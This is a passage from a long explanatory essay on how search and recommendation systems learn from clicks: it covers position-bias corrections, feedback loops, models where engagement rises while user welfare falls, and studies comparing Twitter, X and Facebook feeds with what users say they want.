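A company that randomises its own choices knows their probabilities, but it has to estimate the chance that a person noticed the result in fifth place. Joachims and colleagues did this by experiment. For seven days, their search engine swapped the top result with the result at a randomly chosen rank from 1 to 21. If a result gets clicks from 30% of searchers in first place and 6% in fifth, people notice fifth place 20% as often as first. The method needs only these ratios, because multiplying every probability of being noticed by the same number does not change which ranker scores best. The swaps make some results pages worse, but only a small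 share of searches has to include them.

Intervention harvesting avoids the need for a new experiment by using variation that already exists. Companies constantly test rankers against each other, so the same result for the same query may appear third for some people and sixth for others. This variation may not be random, however. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used the method on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, and they warn that results probably changed position because the ranker was responding to context that the released data leaves out.

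Many companies instead learn the propensities and the relevance together, with a "two-tower" model. One neural network scores the item, another scores the position, and the sum of the two scores predicts the click. In live use, companies drop the position network. If item A only ever appears first and item B only ever second, attributing A's extra clicks to its quality, its position, or any mixture of the two predicts the clicks equally well. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves that separating these effects requires either items that move between positions or items with similar features in different positions. It also shows that when the model misdescribes users' behaviour, a production ranker can amplify the error, particularly if the mistakes correlate with where that ranker places items.

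### Rare evidence and large weights

If people notice a position 1% of the time, a single click there counts as 100 clicks. The estimate is right on average, but it varies widely when there is little data. In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected ranker beat the corrected one when there were few clicks.

The most common remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum value for the propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, the click that counted as 100 now counts as 10. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but brings back some bias against low positions, and it helped in those simulations. Another remedy, self-normalisation, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of observations, so a few huge weights increase both the numerator and the denominator.

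Doubly robust estimators, which Schnabel and colleagues name as a promising next step, start from a model's prediction and use the weights only to correct its errors. Suppose a person's true rating of a film is 4 stars, there is a 1% chance that they rate it, and the model predicts 3.5. Plain weighting gives 400 if they rate the film and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust estimate is 3.5 + 100 × (4 − 3.5) = 53.5 if they rate it and 3.5 otherwise. Both average 4, but the doubly robust estimate varies far less. It is also correct on average if either the prediction or the propensity is correct, hence the name.

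### Where the correction fails

Reweighting clicks cannot correct for items that nobody had a chance to see, because those items have no clicks to reweight. The problem is severe for feeds because most posts are never considered for a given user. X scores a few thousand posts for each user, so nearly all other posts on the site are missing from that user's log. The direct solution is to show some items at random, but the people who see them get worse recommendations.

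Errors in the propensities cause errors in the corrected rates. If people actually notice fifth place 40% of the time, item B's true rate is 10%, the same as A's, and its apparent lead comes only from the wrong propensity. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable but underestimating them could do harm. In both of the 2016 papers, a rough estimate usually worked better than no correction.

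Trust is a different problem because it affects what people do after they notice an item. Searchers click on a top result partly because they trust the search engine to put good results first. Suppose that everyone notices the first result, and that people click on 6% of irrelevant results there because of their position. Item A's 10% click rate then implies that it is relevant to only (0.10 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06) ≈ 4% of people. Dividing by the propensity cannot remove the clicks due to trust because they are added to the rate. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) therefore proposes an "affine" correction, which subtracts the rate of these clicks at each position before dividing.

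Hidden confounders are causes that affect both what gets into the log and how people respond. If a friend recommends a film to somebody, that person is more likely to watch it and perhaps more likely to enjoy it, but the company has no record of the recommendation. Differences between users can also bias what the system learns. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) criticizes existing corrections for assigning everyone the same propensities. Suppose patient scrollers like long articles and other people don't. Clicks low on the page come mostly from patient scrollers, so weights based on an average user give their tastes too much influence.

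### When a system trains on its own choices

Recommenders retrain regularly, so what they show users now determines the data they train on later. Suppose two videos are equally good, and 10% of viewers would click on either. The system shows each to 100 people and, by luck, the first gets 12 clicks and the second 8. A system that always shows the video with the higher click rate now shows only the first. As more people see the first video, its measured rate settles towards 10%, which is still above 8%, so the second is never shown again and its estimate is never corrected. Weighting can't correct the estimate either, because the second video's propensity, its probability of being shown, has fallen to zero. The drift towards longer videos on Kuaishou was a feedback loop of this general kind.

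Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated such loops. Their simulated users pay more attention to the top of a recommended list and pick one item at a time, knowing only roughly how much they will enjoy each. Some of the recommenders train once, and others retrain repeatedly on the resulting choices. According to the summary in *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit that reproduces the study, the loop made users' behaviour more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a matching gain in enjoyment.

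Later simulations partly support this. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop whose recommender retrains on purchases, and finds that most types of recommender concentrate sales on fewer items. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used retail and music-streaming data and found that as simulated users relied more on recommendations, each person's consumption could become more varied while overall demand often became more concentrated on popular items. Both can happen at once because people may add the same items. If three friends who each played one obscure band all switch to the same ten hits, each hears more artists, but all three now hear the same ones.

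These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people choose. There is little long-run evidence from live platforms to check the results against, because outsiders can rarely run experiments there, and the ones they do run are short.

A feedback loop can deprive a system of data even when users make no mistakes. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a searcher who spends a little effort inspecting each result and stops when the best one so far stands out from what she expects of the page. The better the ranking, the more often she stops at the first result. A good ranker therefore collects little evidence about lower results, including evidence that one of them should be ranked higher.

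### The Baidu tests

Researchers developed most of these corrections on simulated clicks, which follow the same model of user behavior that the correction assumes. In 2022 Baidu released a rare dataset for checking them on real clicks, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions and separate expert grades, from 0 to 4, for about 397,000 query-document pairs. The researchers who released the data ran the first tests and found that none of four corrections clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks. Those tests had flaws. One correction used position-bias figures that did not come from Baidu's data, and Hager, Deffayet and colleagues found that a random ordering scored higher than every model in the comparison.

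They cleaned the data and repeated the experiment with better models and careful tuning. The position bias was real, since four ways of estimating it gave similar answers, and every correction they could test on click prediction improved it. The corrections did not improve the rankings as consistently. The table gives DCG@10, which scores the first ten results against the expert grades and gives more weight to higher positions. The last two rows, BM25 and Ma's model, are for comparison.

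| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
| Predicting each click, no correction | 7.55 |
| The same, with inverse-propensity weights | 7.44 |
| The same, as a two-tower model | 7.64 |
| Learning the order of results (LambdaRank), no correction | 8.23 |
| The same, with a correction for position | 8.22 |
| Language model trained on lists of results, no correction | 8.48 |
| The same, with inverse-propensity weights | 7.45 |
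| Ma's model, trained on how far people looked | 9.10 |
| BM25 | 9.54 |

Changing the training objective mattered much more than correcting for position, and the correction weights made the language model much worse. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s that does not learn from clicks, outperformed all the other methods. The click-trained models still did worse than BM25 when its score was added as an input.

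Hager, Deffayet and colleagues suggest several explanations. Models trained on clicks learned only from top-ten results, while the experts also graded much weaker documents from the top thousand. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Experts and searchers may also disagree about what is useful. They stress that the result concerns one dataset. It does not overturn the live test of 2016, which was judged by users' clicks.

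Newer work partly supports the first explanation. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025, some of them Baidu staff) compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on a language model's relevance labels. Clicks worked better for frequent queries and the labels for rarer ones. The click-trained rankers were better at using signs of a document's authority and quality but worse at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones. They improved when the training data included clearly irrelevant documents. Clicks seem to reflect which of several good results people prefer, while the expert test also measures whether a ranker can tell good results from bad ones.

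Other replies attribute the problem to the examination model. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) points out that people stop clicking once they have what they need, so relevant results go unclicked even when they are easy to notice. *RewardRank* (2025) learns a reward for the whole list instead of treating items separately, and reports better agreement with the human grades than several competing methods trained on clicks.

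Ma's model is trained on how far down the page people looked instead of on clicks. If someone goes on to the fourth result, the first three probably contained nothing good enough to end the search. This model scored 9.10, against 7.60 for a model trained on clicks from the same 1.4 million sessions with the same features. It still scored below BM25, and Ma notes that the experts' idea of relevance may differ from the searcher's.

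### What a corrected click rate measures

If every propensity were exactly right, item B's 20% would be the true share of people who click on B when they notice it, which is all that "relevant" means in the examination model. If B has a misleading title, the correction, working as intended, would still move B from fifth place to first, where five times as many people will notice it and click. Applied to watch time, the same weights estimate how long people would have watched the videos they missed, but not whether they would have been glad they watched.

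## How engagement can rise while users end up worse off

Correcting watch time for position and exposure gives a better estimate of how long people would watch. To rank by that estimate in 2012, YouTube also had to assume that people who watch more are happier with what they found. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail even for a company that cares only about its users' happiness, if it can observe only their behaviour.

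A company that recommends more of whatever its users consume can be compared to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest finished it. The guest finishes the second bowl too and goes home wishing they had eaten less. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to infer that the guest wanted more.

### Two selves in one session

In the model, a person scrolls through items one at a time. A reflective self judges whether the time is well spent, and an impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four numbers describe the session:

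- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

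The session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self wants to stop. Until then, both selves would continue, so it makes no difference which is in control. The person sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items in this phase.

In the second phase the person would rather leave, but can do so only after an item that fails to hook the impulsive self. They see one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, or p/(1 − p) on average. So

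expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Only items in the first phase have value, but every item costs W:

expected net utility = v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

Kleinberg and colleagues write this expression in the equivalent form (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). They also set its minimum at zero, because a person who expects to be worse off from opening the app does not open it.

The table uses q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

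| p | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

The company sees only engagement, the middle column. As it makes the feed more moreish, engagement rises by half and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user gains nothing from the service.

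In this result, the user does worse than with a less moreish feed but never worse than without the app, because the model assumes that people correctly predict what a visit is worth to them. If they predict wrongly, the harm can be larger. Someone who believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will keep opening the app, see 19 items a session and lose 4 units each time.

In a variant of the model, the value of successive items fades steadily instead of stopping at a random moment. Suppose the first item is worth 3, each later one is worth 10% less than the one before, and W is still 1. At p = 0 the person watches 11 items and leaves. At p = 0.8 they want to leave after 8, because every further item risks hooking them, yet the average session grows to 12 items and net utility falls from about 9.6 to 8.8. As p rises, engagement climbs, except for a small drop each time the person decides to leave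 one item sooner. These drops are an early warning, but they are easy to miss.

### The content manifold

A company controls p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features of the content such as topic, length or thumbnail style. Each choice produces some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations a company can produce. The shape of this set determines whether raising engagement helps users.

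If better content raises only q, more engagement means more utility. With p = 0 and q at about 0.93, the average session in the example is again 14 items, but net utility is 7 instead of 1.

Often p and v rise together, because people frequently enjoy what grabs their attention. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p in the example. Net utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 11 items. Beyond that point it falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions last nearly 19 items. A company whose content followed this pattern would be right to pursue engagement up to that peak and wrong to pursue it further, but it could not tell from its metrics when it had passed it.

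Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the engaging content must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Moreish content triggers an impulse to keep going, but the second case can happen even when users don't act on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos can get more engagement than a single short one simply because people take longer to get what they came for.

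Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They note that the most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one, which probably isn't true of the most-viewed clickbait. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, value, v, always lies within 0.05 of 1.5, and users view 10 items on the feed that is best for them. By their bound, maximising engagement then loses at most about 1.2 units of utility out of a best possible total of around 5.

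The same reasoning applies to design features such as reminders to take a break. A reminder works like an item that has no value, hooks nobody and satisfies no interest. If one item in ten is a reminder that takes as long as an ordinary item, net utility in the example rises from 1 to 1.3 for users who get stuck (p = 0.8) but falls from 5 to 3.9 for users who don't (p = 0).

### What an incomplete proxy leaves out

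Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a designer who values several things that all draw on one limited budget, and a system that maximises a fixed proxy covering only some of them. The system takes resources from the things the proxy omits whenever doing so raises the proxy. If this process settles, everything omitted ends at its lowest possible level.

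One example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder. It leaves out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and community well-being, which is harder still.

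Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards the proxy, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy is still improving, so the system continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Under the theorem's conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough pushes utility below any given level.

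- More of each thing is always better, and more of each thing always uses up some of the budget.
- Nothing can grow or shrink without limit while the world stays both feasible and acceptable. One way to meet this condition is for each improvement to bring less and less benefit relative to its cost.
- At least one omitted thing can get bad enough, and making it worse keeps freeing resources. In the arithmetic above the damage stops at 14.1 because pushing well-being below zero would free no more attention.

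The limited budget is realistic for a feed, since a person has only so many hours. It is much less clear whether the omitted things can fall without practical limit. The theorem also doesn't show where on the curve a particular feed is now, and in the example, early optimisation did good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to keep a system from making users worse off as it optimizes a proxy for their utility. The system can hold constant everything the proxy leaves out, which is hard when nobody has a list of those things. Or the designer can keep revising the proxy so that it always includes whatever matters most at the margin. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. X's frequent changes to its weights resemble the second approach, but X lacks the knowledge of users' true utility that the theory assumes the designer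 has at every step.

### Whether the reflective self should have the last word

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, which they describe as a perspective they have adopted, not a finding. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues for this view philosophically, using second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For example, someone may want to keep scrolling and also wish they did not want to. The essay draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that learning people's preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices. It also cites an experiment that found self-control problems among people who could set firm limits on their own phone use.

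The reflective self can be mistaken, though. People may believe they ought to prefer documentaries and feel guilty about an evening of comedy that did them good. The basic model also gives no weight to enjoyment after the point where the reflective self would stop, which seems too strict.

The model can allow for this if each item in the second phase is worth x to the person. Net utility in the worked example becomes 5 + (x − 1) × p/(1 − p). At p = 0.8 and x = 0.5, net utility is 3 instead of 1. Counting impulsive enjoyment shrinks the harm, but reverses it only if x is greater than W, that is, if the extra scrolling is worth more than what the person would otherwise have done. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of that alternative, which the platform does not observe.

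### Temptation and the alternatives

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) builds a model around that alternative. Each item has an enrichment, its value to the person, and a temptation, its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. One of the researchers once rented "Lawrence of Arabia" on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

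The table uses invented scores for a person who gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture (on the platform) | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular-science show (on the platform) | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Online gambling (elsewhere) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Exam revision (elsewhere) | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

A tempting recommendation can help or harm the same person, depending on what they would otherwise do. If the alternative is gambling, recommending the lecture fails because the person gambles and gains nothing, while recommending the show keeps them from gambling and gives them 5 points of enrichment. If the alternative is revision, the show leaves them 4 points worse off, while the lecture is dull enough that they go back to their books.

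Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the person picks something else. In their simulations, when the alternatives were worse than the platform's content, ranking by clicks gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings, which is a point in favour of engagement. However, this evidence depends on the model being accurate, because even the test on real film ratings used simulated choices. The theory also fits films and long videos better than social feeds, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

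Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to outings, where the traveller bears the cost of the trip whether or not the place is good. Under one of their rules, the system recommends a place only if the benefit is likely enough to cover that cost, and otherwise it can recommend nothing.

### Return visits as evidence

People may stay in a session on impulse, but deciding to come back next week looks more like a considered choice. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses this idea in a model where users visit more often when the content has enough value and less often when it does not. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, uses it to separate users' impulses from their considered preferences.

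They assume that each visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits in two ways. The impulsive effect is strong and fades quickly, while the effect of real value fades slowly. If the last visit was t days ago, its contribution to the current rate of visits is

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is impulse and the second is value. Each α is the average number of further visits that the effect triggers, and depends on what the person saw. Each β is how fast the effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 in their main experiments. If the two α's are equal, impulse contributes four times as much as value immediately after the visit, but two days later value contributes about 100 times as much as impulse. People therefore probably value content that brings them back after several days.

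Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times can identify both effects, given enough data. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different speeds, that the content of sessions varies enough, and that what the person sees does not depend on when they visited before. Ordinary feeds may not meet the last condition, since what they show often depends on how recently the person visited.

The experiments used synthetic data generated by the model itself. The method recovered the person's preferences, and ranking by estimated value gave far more utility than ranking by engagement when the two selves' preferences conflicted. But when both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate the two sets of preferences. This is a serious weakness because habits can last for months and the model leaves out long-term addiction, so a compulsive user who returned every day for a year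 would look satisfied.

The amount of data the method needs is also a problem. The experiment on fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app 20 times a day would need about 140 years to produce as many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would blur the individual differences that the method is meant to find.

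They also warn against using the number of daily users to measure value, because a company could raise that number by making every session so moreish that people keep coming back on impulse alone.

### What it would take to estimate p

A log of session lengths, however long, cannot show how well off users are. In the two-selves model, swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, so the log could at best show that the two values are 0.9 and 0.8, but not which is which. With v = 3 and W = 1, net utility is 16 if q is 0.9 and p is 0.8, but only 1 if the values are swapped.

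Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data that could break the tie. The most direct is to ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. If they wanted 10 items and saw 14, then p/(1 − p) = 4 and p is 0.8. A survey after each session also helps, because among long sessions, satisfaction should rise with length if q is larger than p and fall if p is larger.

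Experiments with the interface give indirect evidence. If many people leave as soon as a break reminder appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. A change that lengthens sessions while driving some people away also suggests a rise in p. These inferences all depend on the designer's prior assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people.

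Even with a good estimate of p, a platform should not simply try to minimize it. In the example where value and moreishness rise together, the feed that is best for users has a p of 0.5 and gives them an average of one unwanted item per session. A feed with no unwanted items is worse for them, and the number of unwanted items would also be zero if nobody used the app.

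## What studies find when engagement is compared with what users say they want

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a feed can hold people's attention while leaving them worse off. To measure how often real feeds do this, researchers usually ask people about the items they saw.

How well engagement matches what users want depends on what users are asked. Somebody can enjoy a post that mocks a politician, wish on reflection that their feed had fewer posts like it, and believe that such posts make politics worse for everyone. YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video, which is mostly about whether they liked it. Facebook's "worth your time" question is closer to asking whether people are glad, on reflection, that they saw a post, and Facebook has also asked whether a post is "good for the world". A feed can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so studies that seem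 to disagree have sometimes used different questions.

### Twitter's feed, rated tweet by tweet

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether Twitter users wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person. They also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one, what the author seemed to feel and what they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they felt about that side after reading the tweet.

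The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers about chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
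| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

Users say they want tweets from the algorithm only slightly more or less than chronological ones. If their answers followed a bell curve, they would want a tweet from the algorithm more than a chronological one about 52% of the time, and the figure would be about 45% for political tweets from the algorithm. The two feeds differ much more in how much people use them. Twitter kept a holdout group on a chronological feed from 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which that group saw roughly 38% fewer tweets a day.

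Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because companies choose rankings that bring people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The algorithm seems to select tweets that provoke a reaction, and people like some of those reactions.

Using the same tweets, the researchers then built a third feed of the ten that each person most wanted to see. It had less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. It also contained fewer tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the range of opinion did not narrow. But that rule adds a judgement about what is good for others to the user's stated preference.

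The in-group result may not generalise beyond politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement raised people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference lowered it. People may favour their own race or religion on impulse but their own party deliberately.

The third feed also had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of them already picked for engagement. Civil posts from the other side may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to choose them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the algorithm had influenced whom people followed.

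### X's feed and users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated their own values on a standard psychological scale with 19 items, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and a language model trained on human ratings scored posts for the same values. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

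They measured how closely rankings of the 19 values matched, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. The algorithm favoured posts expressing conformity to rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing care and concern for others. For any single person, a correlation of −0.15 across 19 values could easily be chance, but the average over hundreds of people is reliably below zero.

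| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values people thought it amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the misalignment. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they object to, the algorithm may learn to show them more of those posts. Likes and reposts, which fit people's values fairly well, would then have too little influence to correct this.

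This explanation is plausible but the evidence for it is thin. The engagement data come from 149 people and 961 actions, so 6.8% would be about 65 replies. Both correlations for replies are also close to zero, which suggests that people reply with little regard to their values, not that they seek out posts opposed to them. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says the party gap could instead reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts on X. The paper found more engagement with content people disagreed with only in Democrats' replies, while likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fitted people's values. Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports this greater engagement of users in general.

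X has also changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, acknowledged in response to the study that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that X had since given much more weight to replies to friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The evidence for both the change and its effect is this account from a company insider.

General values are also an indirect measure of what people want from a feed, since a user who values tradition most may open X for basketball scores. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) addresses this by letting people choose which values their feed should favour, and reports that the resulting feeds differ substantially from engagement-ranked ones.

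### Wanting good news and clicking on bad

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but engaged with both about equally.

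This study illustrates the gap well but is poor evidence of how common it is, because the final sample was 20 people and Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone who showed no gap. They also defined the gap generously. A person qualified by engaging with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or none, even though one coin is close to an even share of ten coins across eight posts (1.25 each).

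In interviews, the same people arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary user. Their feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and were less similar to a feed ranked by total engagement than random orderings were. Unlike the stated-preference feed on Twitter, their feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement feed. People may be more even-handed when they choose for somebody else, but 30% of these participants were political independents, which could also explain the variety.

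Larger datasets suggest that the pull of unreliable news is widespread. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that links to lower-quality news sites drew more engagement than links to better ones posted by the same user. Because the comparison is between posts by the same user, the difference can't be explained by people who share lower-quality news having more followers. The comparison doesn't show what readers thought of the links afterwards.

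### "Good for the world"

Facebook asked samples of its users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. According to an internal analysis from 2020 that Cunningham and colleagues quote, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, were less often "good for the world" and more often "bad for the world" than average.

The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and had tried demoting them. People saw fewer such posts but opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and adopted a milder version, which left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce visits. This matters for the argument that return visits show considered preferences, because people came back more often to a feed with more posts that users were likely to call bad for the world.

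The survey has a weakness on political subjects, where people may call a post bad for the world because it helps the other party. Participants in the Twitter study kept hostile posts that targeted their opponents, so a company that averaged such answers without considering who gave them might learn only which party has more users.

### Taking the algorithm away

If engagement ranking serves people badly, they might be better off with a chronological feed. The largest public test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

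The chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and it increased political content on both. But on Facebook, it reduced uncivil content and showed people more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant change in how people felt about the opposing party.

The algorithm in this comparison ranked posts by more than engagement, because Facebook also demotes sources it considers unreliable. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made 63 temporary emergency changes to its feed around the election, many of them during the experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset supplied by Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views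 fell by about 24% in that period.

In a rough calculation, if the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 100 in the chronological feed, it was about 59 in the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes had lowered that share by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have produced about 59/0.76 = 78. It would still have shown a smaller share than the chronological feed, but by about 22% instead of 41%. Bagchi and colleagues caution that the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and cover periods that do not line up exactly. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the changes' effect, in which case the ordinary algorithm's share would have been higher than 78.

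Exposure to untrustworthy sources may also matter less for attitudes than people assume. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that average users saw little of this content and that a small group saw most of it. A multi-month experiment that cut exposure by about 70% had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers specified in advance. Other companies' feeds may differ. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching people on X from a chronological to an algorithmic feed shifted their political opinions.

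### How much use people would rather avoid

People may have spent less time on the chronological feed because it was duller and served them less well, or because it didn't keep them scrolling past the point where they wanted to stop.

In 2022 the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar apps less for a few weeks. Those participants kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Other participants received a tool for limiting their own future use, and it reduced their use substantially without any payment. People who always used an app as much as they wanted would have no reason to set limits in advance. The economists fitted a model to the results and estimated that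 self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

By that estimate, most social media use is not a lapse of self-control, which supports treating engagement as a sign of what people want. But the 31% of use that is attributed to such lapses is more than the 20% of time that Facebook lost in the chronological experiment, so all or none of the lost time could have been scrolling that people would rather have avoided. The estimate also covers all use of the apps, so it does not separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, friends or boredom.

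### Films and sofas

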